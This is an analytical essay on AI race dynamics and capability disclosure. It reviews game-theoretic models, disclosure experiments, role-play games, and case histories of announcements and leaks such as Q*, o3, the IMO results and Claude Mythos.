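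The first row fits the paper's summary, that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The second row is an exception, because public information is safer than private when enmity is lower and capability matters less relative to risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body, where they suggest that teams share more in such cases and keep their knowledge secret when capability matters more or enmity is higher. In the third row, raising the number of teams from two to five makes the race much more dangerous and leaves almost no difference between private and public information.

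Total ignorance is the safest case throughout, but a developer that has tested its internal model can't return to it and must choose between the second and third columns. Even that comparison is rough, because a single developer's disclosure informs rivals about one team rather than all of them.

### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but allow a weaker competitor to win by luck. Two states race for a powerful and dangerous military technology. The performance k of each is again its capability minus its safety, and state i beats state j with probability

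exp(mk_i) / [exp(mk_i) + exp(mk_j)].

The race's decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time when m is 5 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Public information makes states compete less if it shows that they are far apart, since the laggard gains little by cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. If it shows that they are close, they cut their precautions to get ahead, though they cut less when luck plays a larger part in the race. If two states know that they are exactly tied, the model's equations imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity and a lower m means that luck matters more. With an enmity of 0.9, safety is only 0.11 when m is 20, but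 0.44 when m is 5. When m is below about 2.2, they take no risk, because a small advantage in so random a race isn't worth the chance of a disaster.

Under secrecy, a state that knows it is weak will cut corners even if its rival is just as weak or far out of reach. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more and such a state wins more often, so secrecy becomes more dangerous than openness. In one set of simulations, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy is riskier when m is below 6 and openness is riskier when m is above 6. At the same μ and η, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent under both secrecy and openness.

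In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues reply to the earlier paper that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive." They add that leading AI labs had been publishing their capabilities while still investing heavily in safety, which one would not expect from the 2013 model. This is weak evidence, since labs have other reasons to invest in safety, such as customers and regulation. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

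Their historical examples show that the effect of a disclosure depends heavily on whether rivals can believe it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a cost of secrecy. However, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had publicly boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", so the Americans were reacting partly to a false disclosure that they could not check. An AI developer that exaggerates a capability jump could provoke the same reaction.

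The launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a disclosure nobody could doubt. The United States was only four months from launching its own satellite, and President Eisenhower, who had given the programme low priority, sped it up. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model but can't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

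Applying the result to AI requires knowing how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one.

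In their model, decisiveness is fixed during the race. But announcing a capability jump can change it by showing rivals that a goal is within reach and worth a concentrated effort. Openness could therefore be safe until a developer has something dramatic to announce. States in the model also cannot choose whether to disclose. A developer that wanted to discourage its rivals would reveal a large lead and hide a narrow one. Rivals who understood this would infer from silence that they were close, as in the unravelling argument, and would race anyway.

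### Seeing a rival stop

The models so far concern information about capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies information about behaviour. Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

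If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop no later than the point where another step forward, with the rival standing still, would add proportionally less to profit than to the risk of losing everything. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a firm stopping takes time to reach its rival. A firm that stops will fall behind, and remain exposed to disaster, until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until the disaster happens. In the paper's main numerical example, this can happen only if the average delay is longer than 15 time units. With faster detection, two firms that are certain to be rational always stop eventually.

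The outcome also depends on trust if a rival may be "crazy", Fudenberg and Koh's term for a firm that never stops, whatever the risk. Rational firms can then stop early in two ways. Both can stop at an expected moment, each trusting the other to do the same, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it learns of this.

Faster detection has opposite effects on these two forms of cooperation. It helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it undermines stopping together, because each firm is tempted to keep going for a while to see whether the other has really stopped, and loses little by doing so when detection is fast.

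The paper's example has a discount rate of 0.1 and a disaster rate of 1 per time unit, and each firm's profit rises at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and falls at 0.25 with its rival's. As multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever about 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74, about 0.44 less than it would get by racing. If the odds that a rival is rational are 9 to 100, then in 109 such encounters a firm that always stops loses a total of about 44 to the 100 crazy rivals, who never stop, and must make up this loss with the 9 rational ones.

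- If detection takes 3.3 time units on average, racing on until the news arrives is worth 4.4 against a rational rival that has stopped. Stopping together is worth 5.6 more, or 50 over nine encounters. This exceeds 44, so stopping together can hold.
- If detection takes 1 time unit, racing on until the news arrives is worth 6.9, and the advantage of stopping together falls to 28 over nine encounters. Stopping first gains only about 32 compared with racing forever. Neither covers the loss, so both firms race until the disaster.
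- If detection takes half a time unit, stopping first gains about 46, which is enough.

Early stopping thus disappears once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units and becomes possible again below about 0.56. But at half a time unit, the proven upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is still 90 percent, and even instant detection lowers it only to about 30 percent.

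Trust in this example is also very low, with about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational. With these numbers, faster detection can do harm only if that chance is between about 7 and 12 percent. With more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together breaks down. The result is therefore an argument against modestly improving monitoring between developers who strongly distrust each other, but a poor argument against monitoring in general.

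Lack of trust is a practical problem too. According to an article in Lawfare, AI labs kept going because none could be confident that the others would also pause. The article quotes Anthropic's condition that each lab verify "that the others have actually stopped." Outsiders would need to see internal models to verify this. If a developer reveals only what it releases, rivals can't tell whether a period without releases means it has stopped or is working in private.

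### Hiding progress for a fixed time

In practice, a firm that pauses development can resume it, and can threaten to do so. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. If it goes above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits.

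In this model, pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, as fast as safety does. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms discount future profit at rate r.

They then add a monitoring lag L between the moment a firm develops a capability internally and the moment it deploys the model. Until deployment, the rival can't see the capability, and it neither earns money nor creates risk. If a firm secretly switches from pacing to full speed, its rival keeps pacing for L time units before finding out and racing too. By then the cheater has a lead of L(1 − g), which its rival can't close.

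Whether pacing survives depends on the risk of disaster. In the simplest case, the hazard has the same value λ at every point above the safety threshold. A firm that races while its rival paces raises the growth rate of its profit by (1 − g)α. Once the rival races too, the increase is only (1 − g)(α − β). These two numbers separate the three regions of the paper's Proposition 4:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays even when both firms do it, and no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
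- If λ is between the two values, racing pays only while the rival is still pacing. Pacing can then hold if the lag is no longer than some limit L*.
- If λ is at least (1 − g)α, racing doesn't pay even against a rival that never responds, so pacing can hold at any lag.

When the hazard rises with distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the same logic but replace λ in the first comparison with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

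The following example is purely illustrative. Let α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5, r = 0.3 and λ = 0.15. The two boundaries are 0.10 and 0.25, so this race falls in the middle region. Pacing forever is worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)] = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

A firm that starts racing in secret gets one stream of profit while its rival paces and another after its rival responds. Put a = r − α + βg + λ = 0.1 and b = r − α + β + λ = 0.25. The two streams add up to

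B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b = 10(1 − e^(−0.1L)) + 4e^(−0.1L) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1L).

Racing is worth 4 with no lag and 4.57 with a lag of 1. Both are less than pacing is worth, so a firm prefers to pace. With a lag of 3, racing is worth 5.56, which is more than pacing. The two are equal when e^(−0.1L) = 5/6, so the threshold lag is L* = 10 ln 1.2, or about 1.8 time units.

This limit is very sensitive to the hazard:

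| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 |
| 0.24 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 or more | any |

Transparency thus matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms that see little danger to themselves race even in full view of each other, while those that see enough hold back even when they could cheat unseen. Only the firms' own losses affect this choice, since in the model they ignore harm to everyone else. Evidence that a new capability is dangerous could therefore support pacing in a second way, by convincing firms that the hazard is higher than they had assumed. The model does not include this effect, because both firms know the hazard from the start.

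In the example, one time unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to raise its own profit by about 65 percent if its rival stands still, so it has no fixed length in days. If everything in the example happened twice as fast, the longest tolerable lag would halve in days. A delay of the same number of days therefore becomes harder to reconcile with pacing as AI progress speeds up.

Two features of the race model limit what it can show about a capability jump. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not ensure it. The race model also assumes that an AI system has no effect until its developer deploys it, but the most worrying jump may be a system that speeds up work on its successors before it is deployed. Secret progress would then build on itself, which should make cheating more attractive and shorten the tolerable lag.

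### Why the results differ

In the first two models, each side chooses its safety level once, so no one can reward a rival's restraint or punish a lack of it. Information can still change how hard a state or team competes, and learning that a rival is close does harm because the only available response is to cut corners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same information lets a firm make its own restraint depend on its rival's, and a firm that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues themselves mention agreements as a way out of a dangerous race, and add that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements require.

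The models also differ in what outsiders observe. In the one-off races, public information is a single, complete disclosure of where everyone stands. It affects risk by revealing the gap between rivals, which may be reassuring or alarming. In the later models, outsiders see a stream of news about what firms are doing, which affects risk by shortening the time in which a firm can act unseen. Studying only whether rivals know each other's capabilities will miss this benefit of ongoing news.

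*Racing to Ruin* shows, though, that continuous observation isn't enough by itself. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, so it can't punish a rival that keeps going and can only hope that the rival is rational.

A third difference is who gets the profit. In the one-off races, one side builds the technology and the other gets, at best, the value of a rival's success. With high enmity, a laggard has little to lose from a disaster and a strong reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning until a disaster happens, so even the firm that is behind has something to protect. Each firm's threat to race if it discovers the other cheating is a deterrent because the cheater still has future profits to lose. If a brief lead decided the race permanently, the threat would come too late.

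Economists can't settle from theory alone how close AI is to a winner-takes-all race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that decide once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve their goal. Commitment devices improve the outcome in some of the paper's settings, even though the race happens only once.

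*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly advances from the start of a 36-month pause while the leader waits, it overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first once it restarts. Secret progress is therefore a serious threat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it before either side finishes.

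### Announcing one jump or committing to reveal all progress

When a developer announces a capability jump, rivals learn where it stood on one date, but not how soon they would hear of the next jump. In the illustrative example, if the usual lag is 3 time units, secret racing is worth 5.56 and pacing is worth 5. A single announcement leaves both values unchanged. If both firms commit to reveal all internal progress within 1 time unit, the value of secret racing falls to 4.57, below that of pacing, so the firms can sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator track it from inside the company.

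The timing of a commitment to disclose also matters. Suppose that two developers are pacing and one secretly pulls ahead. Announcing the jump would reveal that it has stopped pacing, and its rival plans to respond to that by racing, so the developer would prefer to keep quiet for as long as it can. A commitment made before the jump makes secretly pulling ahead less attractive, but it does little to deter this if the developer can drop it as soon as it has something to hide.

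One developer's commitment doesn't bind its rivals. How much a firm gains by cheating depends on how long others take to notice. If only one of the two firms in the example becomes transparent, it removes its own incentive to cheat, but the other can still race unseen for 3 time units and come out ahead. In these models, rivals have no reason to follow a developer that opens up alone unless they expect pacing to result.

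A commitment must also allow for the pace of progress. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during a pause, which shortens the time a follower would need to catch a leader that stands still, from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year of mutual restraint and 5.7 after two years. If the follower began to cheat at month 12 and the leader took ten months to notice, the leader would already have lost its lead, although the same delay would have been short enough at the start.

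Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every violation. With the payoffs Gan assumes, about a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. Gan invented these payoffs for illustration, so the 32 percent figure is no guide to how much monitoring a real agreement would need.

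The four race models leave out some risks of disclosure. A rival in those models learns how capable a developer is but can't use the information to improve its own technology. In Gan's model, by contrast, the follower gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Although that share follows from the model's assumptions and isn't a measurement, it suggests that a disclosure commitment should cover what internal models can do and how fast they are improving, but not how the developer built them. Gan also cites an argument from arms control research that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

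Without a prior commitment, a developer that finds a jump in its internal model is in a situation closer to the one-off race. How rivals respond to an announcement then depends on facts the developer may not know well, especially how close those rivals are. They may compete less if they are far behind, but if they are only a few months behind and believe a small lead will decide the race, the announcement gives them a reason to cut their own safety work.

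## Experiments with disclosure games and race games

The disclosure models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and the race models assume that developers respond to their rivals in a calculated way. Economists can test both assumptions by paying people to play simple versions of these games. In disclosure experiments, people are too trusting when they hear nothing. A recent experiment on an AI race is less informative about disclosure, because every player could see the rival's progress.

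### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument with a simple game. A sender learns a secret number and can either show it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guesses the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. If unravelling worked, a receiver who saw nothing would guess the lowest possible number.

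In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Senders who withheld more expected receivers to guess higher when a sender stayed silent, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran a version of the game with numbers from 1 to 5. Senders who drew a 1 or a 2 showed it only 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent across all numbers. Receivers who saw no number guessed close to 3, the average of the five, as if they had learned nothing from the silence. But if each number came up equally often, these rates imply that 78 percent of the hidden numbers were a 1 or a 2. Because receivers guessed so high, senders with low numbers gained by hiding them.

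Farina and Leccese then gave each sender two numbers, expecting receivers who saw only one to become suspicious. Senders expected this too, so they disclosed more, and the share of 1s and 2s that they showed doubled to 33.4 percent. But receivers did not become suspicious, and still guessed close to 3 for a hidden number. A developer might likewise disclose more test results if any gaps would be visible beside the published ones, even if few readers noticed the gaps.

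Trusting receivers only partly explain why senders withhold information. Farina and Leccese cite a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which some senders withheld their information even though the receiver was played by a computer and so could not be naive.

Feedback made a large difference. When Jin and colleagues gave participants feedback, play moved towards the unravelling prediction as people learned. Two earlier experiments had found the same. A study of American streetcar companies in the 1890s also found that disclosure increased with learning.

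The public gets little feedback of this kind about AI developers. It learned in April 2026 what Anthropic had been testing since February, but outsiders rarely find out what a developer was holding back in a month when it announced nothing. People who hear nothing are therefore likely to keep believing what they already believed. If developers tend to keep quiet about dangerous capabilities, the public will underestimate the danger. Rivals and regulators follow the industry more closely and may learn faster.

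Receivers in the basic game also have an advantage over the public, because they know the sender has a number to hide. Farina and Leccese mention two experiments in which the sender might have had nothing to disclose, as in Dye's model. The results broadly matched the theory, in which some senders are silent only because they have nothing to disclose.

### Choosing which results to show

A developer that announces a capability jump must also choose which results to publish. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders N pieces of imperfect evidence about a hidden state and let them show at most K. K was 1 or 3, and N was either K, 10 or 50. When N equaled K, senders could hide evidence but couldn't pick the best from a larger pool.

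When N equalled K, senders often hid unfavourable evidence. With 10 or 50 pieces to choose from, they almost always showed something, usually the best they had. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not enough. They misjudged hidden and hand-picked evidence by similar amounts, but hand-picking distorted their judgements more overall because senders did it much more often.

A reported success is weaker evidence of a strong model when the developer chose it from a larger pool of attempts. Suppose a weak model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten and a strong model one time in two. If the developer ran the task once and reports a success, the strong model is five times as likely as the weak one to have produced it. If the developer ran it 50 times and picks one success to report, even the weak model had a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so readers learn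 almost nothing about which model the developer has.

A rule requiring developers to publish a fixed number of results would therefore achieve little, because a developer with many results would publish only its best. Simulations by Farina and colleagues gave mixed results for mandatory disclosure even when N equalled K. A minority of senders were "deception averse": they showed their best evidence when the state was high, but withheld it when the state was low and the evidence would have misled the receiver. A mandate would have removed the information that receivers could get from these senders' silence.

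Receivers in this experiment knew how many pieces of evidence the sender had. Readers of a developer's announcement often don't know how many tests the developer ran, so requiring developers to state the number would help readers judge the results. But Farina and colleagues warn that policies meant to discourage selection can backfire.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won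 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60 percent version faced a 30 percent risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

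These rules made a tiny lead very valuable, so the race was extremely decisive in the sense used in the race models. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent version, that was worth about 99 units on average.

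Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent version and 55.8 percent in the 60 percent version. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

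They added the 10 percent version later. Its players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more often than players in either other version. However, 69 percent of these players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions are not statistically significant.

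The paper's main findings come from an exploratory logistic regression analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. In the fullest model, a player at an average position who had just chosen Safe had 1.84 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That is enough to raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 percent. Players who began with an Unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe later, but this result is only marginally significant (coefficient 0.217).

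The effect of being ahead or behind depends on what both players had just done. Combining the coefficients of the fullest model gives the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead:

| Choices in the previous round | Combined coefficient | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
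| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, as the paper's title suggests. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the model leaves out the first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Position has no clear effect if the model ignores the previous round's combination of choices.

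The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe even if they did not fear losing. Since only a winner could suffer a setback, a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 units more per round. In a real AI race, a developer that fell behind could still be harmed by a disaster that affected everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their experiment leaves out such shared risks.

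The evidence that players respond to a rival's Unsafe choice is stronger, but still uncertain. In a separate analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), equivalent to an increase of about a third in the odds of choosing Unsafe. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs who were less careful throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the coefficients describe associations and do not isolate the effect of one player's choice on the other's.

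They also compare the data with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At the highest risk, the model favours players who start with Safe and then copy their rival. But it fits the data best when payoffs have almost no influence on which strategies spread, so it adds little evidence that players were responding strategically.

### An experiment that hides the rival's progress

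Each player in this race saw the rival's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress after every round. The experiment never varied this disclosure, so it can't show whether hiding the information would have made players more careful. Players who couldn't see a rival choose Unsafe couldn't have copied that choice, but they might have assumed the rival would choose Unsafe and done the same from the start.

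A better test would keep the same race and randomly assign pairs to four conditions:

- Both players see everything after each round.
- Neither sees anything about the other until the end.
- Both see the other's choices and progress two rounds late.
- Each player decides after every round whether to reveal their true position.

Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of public information. The third would test whether a monitoring lag makes restraint harder to sustain, and the fourth would show whether players reveal wide leads and hide narrow ones. Some pairs should start level and others far apart, since the race models predict that openness is more dangerous when rivals are close. A setback should cost both players their earnings, so that the player who is behind is not protected from it. The experimenters should also pay players for accurate guesses about their rival's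 position, to find out how they interpret silence.

Such an experiment would need more players than the existing versions, which had between 97 and 136 each. If disclosure had about as large an effect as cutting the maximum risk from 90 to 10 percent, roughly a third of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 140 players per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They would actually need more, because the two players in a pair influence each other.

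Studies of feedback hint at what such an experiment might find. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes an experiment in which more frequent feedback made people take fewer risks when their pay did not depend on beating others, but more risks when it did. In another experiment, by Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009), telling people more often where they stood had no effect on their effort. The first result is consistent with the fear that openness encourages racing, but frequent updates in a contest are quite different from one sudden announcement of a rival's breakthrough.

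### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing games allow secrecy, spying and broken promises, which the laboratory race left out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, run between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Every team commits to its moves before learning the others' moves, and teams can keep research or political actions secret from everyone but the facilitator.

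When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. But secrecy was also dangerous. Teams often hacked each other to steal or sabotage research, and some learned only near the end that they had lost their lead to a thief. Companies also secretly broke agreements they had signed. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not.

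In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The runner-up might have learned of the leader's progress from published research or by spying. The race models leave out such attacks. The risk of an attack could make a disclosure dangerous even if it convinces a rival that it cannot catch up.

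Teams also sometimes had reason to keep safety research private, because publishing it could reveal how to build more capable systems. This left them unsure, late in the game, how far others' safety work had progressed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count this uncertainty among the causes of instability. They also observed that military build-ups, which are hard to hide, seemed less destabilising than cyber capabilities built up in secret.

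These observations come without a comparison group, so they can't show that public research caused the racing. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of many moves and later wrote about what they remembered. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Governments fell behind the companies in most games, but this is weak evidence for earlier disclosure because the designers had built the game so that it would happen unless governments acted early.

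In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge probably made the moves more realistic, but they did not risk losing a real company or war. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. People responsible for a real system might be more cautious, or they might face commercial pressure that the players did not.

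## How recent capability jumps became public: announcements, demonstrations, leaks and incidents

Since 2023, AI developers have repeatedly had to decide when to disclose a major capability jump. Some announced it on a date they chose, or demonstrated it by publishing work that only an unreleased model could have done. Others lost control of the timing when somebody leaked the news or when a model broke into another organisation's computers. The cases differ in who knew before the public did, how long the developer had known, what evidence came with the news, how much of the information was wrong or missing, and what the developer did next.

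### The Q* rumour

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. In the version of the story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters acknowledged that it relied on two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that when Reuters asked about the story, OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an email to staff. Q* could reportedly pass basic mathematics tests.

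Hints had appeared earlier. According to The Decoder, an anonymous account wrote in mid-September that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence internally. Altman repeated the claim on Reddit, then edited his post to say he was only repeating a meme. On November 16, shortly before his dismissal, he told a summit that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI advanced the frontier. Outsiders could not tell which of these remarks were serious.

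Later events supported the 2023 rumour about where OpenAI's research was heading, but not about how urgent it was. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. In September of that year, the company released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI therefore probably did have an important advance in mathematical reasoning about ten months before the public could use it. However, The Verge reported, also from an unnamed source, that the board had never received such a letter, and o1 was no threat to humanity.

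### Previews with a chosen date

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1, by publishing test scores and inviting outside safety researchers to apply for early access. The model had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which ran its own reasoning test on o3, reported a score of 87.5 percent at the most expensive setting.

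OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, 117 days after the preview, but the released model was not quite the same as the one previewed. The research group Epoch AI measured the released version at about 10 percent on FrontierMath, and ARC Prize measured it at 53 percent on its reasoning test at a medium setting. OpenAI had tested the December version with far more computing power, so the preview gave accurate early warning of what such models could do but was a poor guide to how the version customers received would perform.

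In July 2025 a dispute arose over the timing of two announcements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each tested an experimental model on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Both models solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on July 19 and Google on July 21, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google had entered officially, and the organisers certified its score. OpenAI had not entered, and relied on three former medallists to grade each proof.

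*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) collects both companies' accounts of the timing of their announcements. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the olympiad's board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did, and that nobody had requested a later date. Both accounts can be true, since the organisers may have asked official participants to wait longer than one board member asked OpenAI to wait.

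Getting stronger evidence delayed Google's announcement by two days, and OpenAI got most of the publicity. When a developer submits its results to outside checks, a rival that skips them can announce first. A two-day delay matters little for a mathematics contest, but developers have the same incentive to skip outside checks for a model with dangerous skills, where checking takes longer and an unchecked claim could do more harm.

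Neither company had held the news for long. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the push for this contest had taken perhaps a couple of months and that he had once thought a gold medal in 2025 very unlikely. The odds on prediction markets had also been low. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. The announcements changed many outsiders' expectations, though specialists who looked at the problems had less reason to revise theirs.

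Altman said OpenAI would not release a model this capable for "many months". Google said its own model was very close to the Gemini model it already offered, and planned to give the new one to trusted testers soon.

### The Mythos leak and the announcement that followed

Claude Mythos Preview became public twice, first through a leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed the model on March 26, 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. Anthropic's website management software made uploaded files public by default. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the files. Pauwels, whom Fortune asked to review them, counted close to 3,000 unpublished items. Most were discarded images and banners, but they included a plan for a private retreat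 for European chief executives and a draft blog post announcing the model.

Fortune told Anthropic about the exposed files that Thursday. Anthropic cut off public access to them, blamed "human error" and confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model with early-access customers. It called the model "a step change" but gave no test results.

Anthropic said more in the draft. It wrote that it had finished training the model, that the model was far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, and that more such models would follow and could outpace defenders. It planned to give defenders access first. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) adds that one version of the draft called the model Mythos and another called it Capybara, though the second version's subtitle still used the name Mythos. Readers at first had to work out that both names referred to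 the same model.

Anthropic made its own announcement on April 7, twelve days after the leak. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three examples of flaws that the model had found and maintainers had since fixed. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

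For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a report but doesn't reveal its contents. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the report, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had written the report by April 7. Until then, they must take the seriousness of the flaw on trust. This method lets a developer commit to a claim about a dangerous capability without helping attackers.

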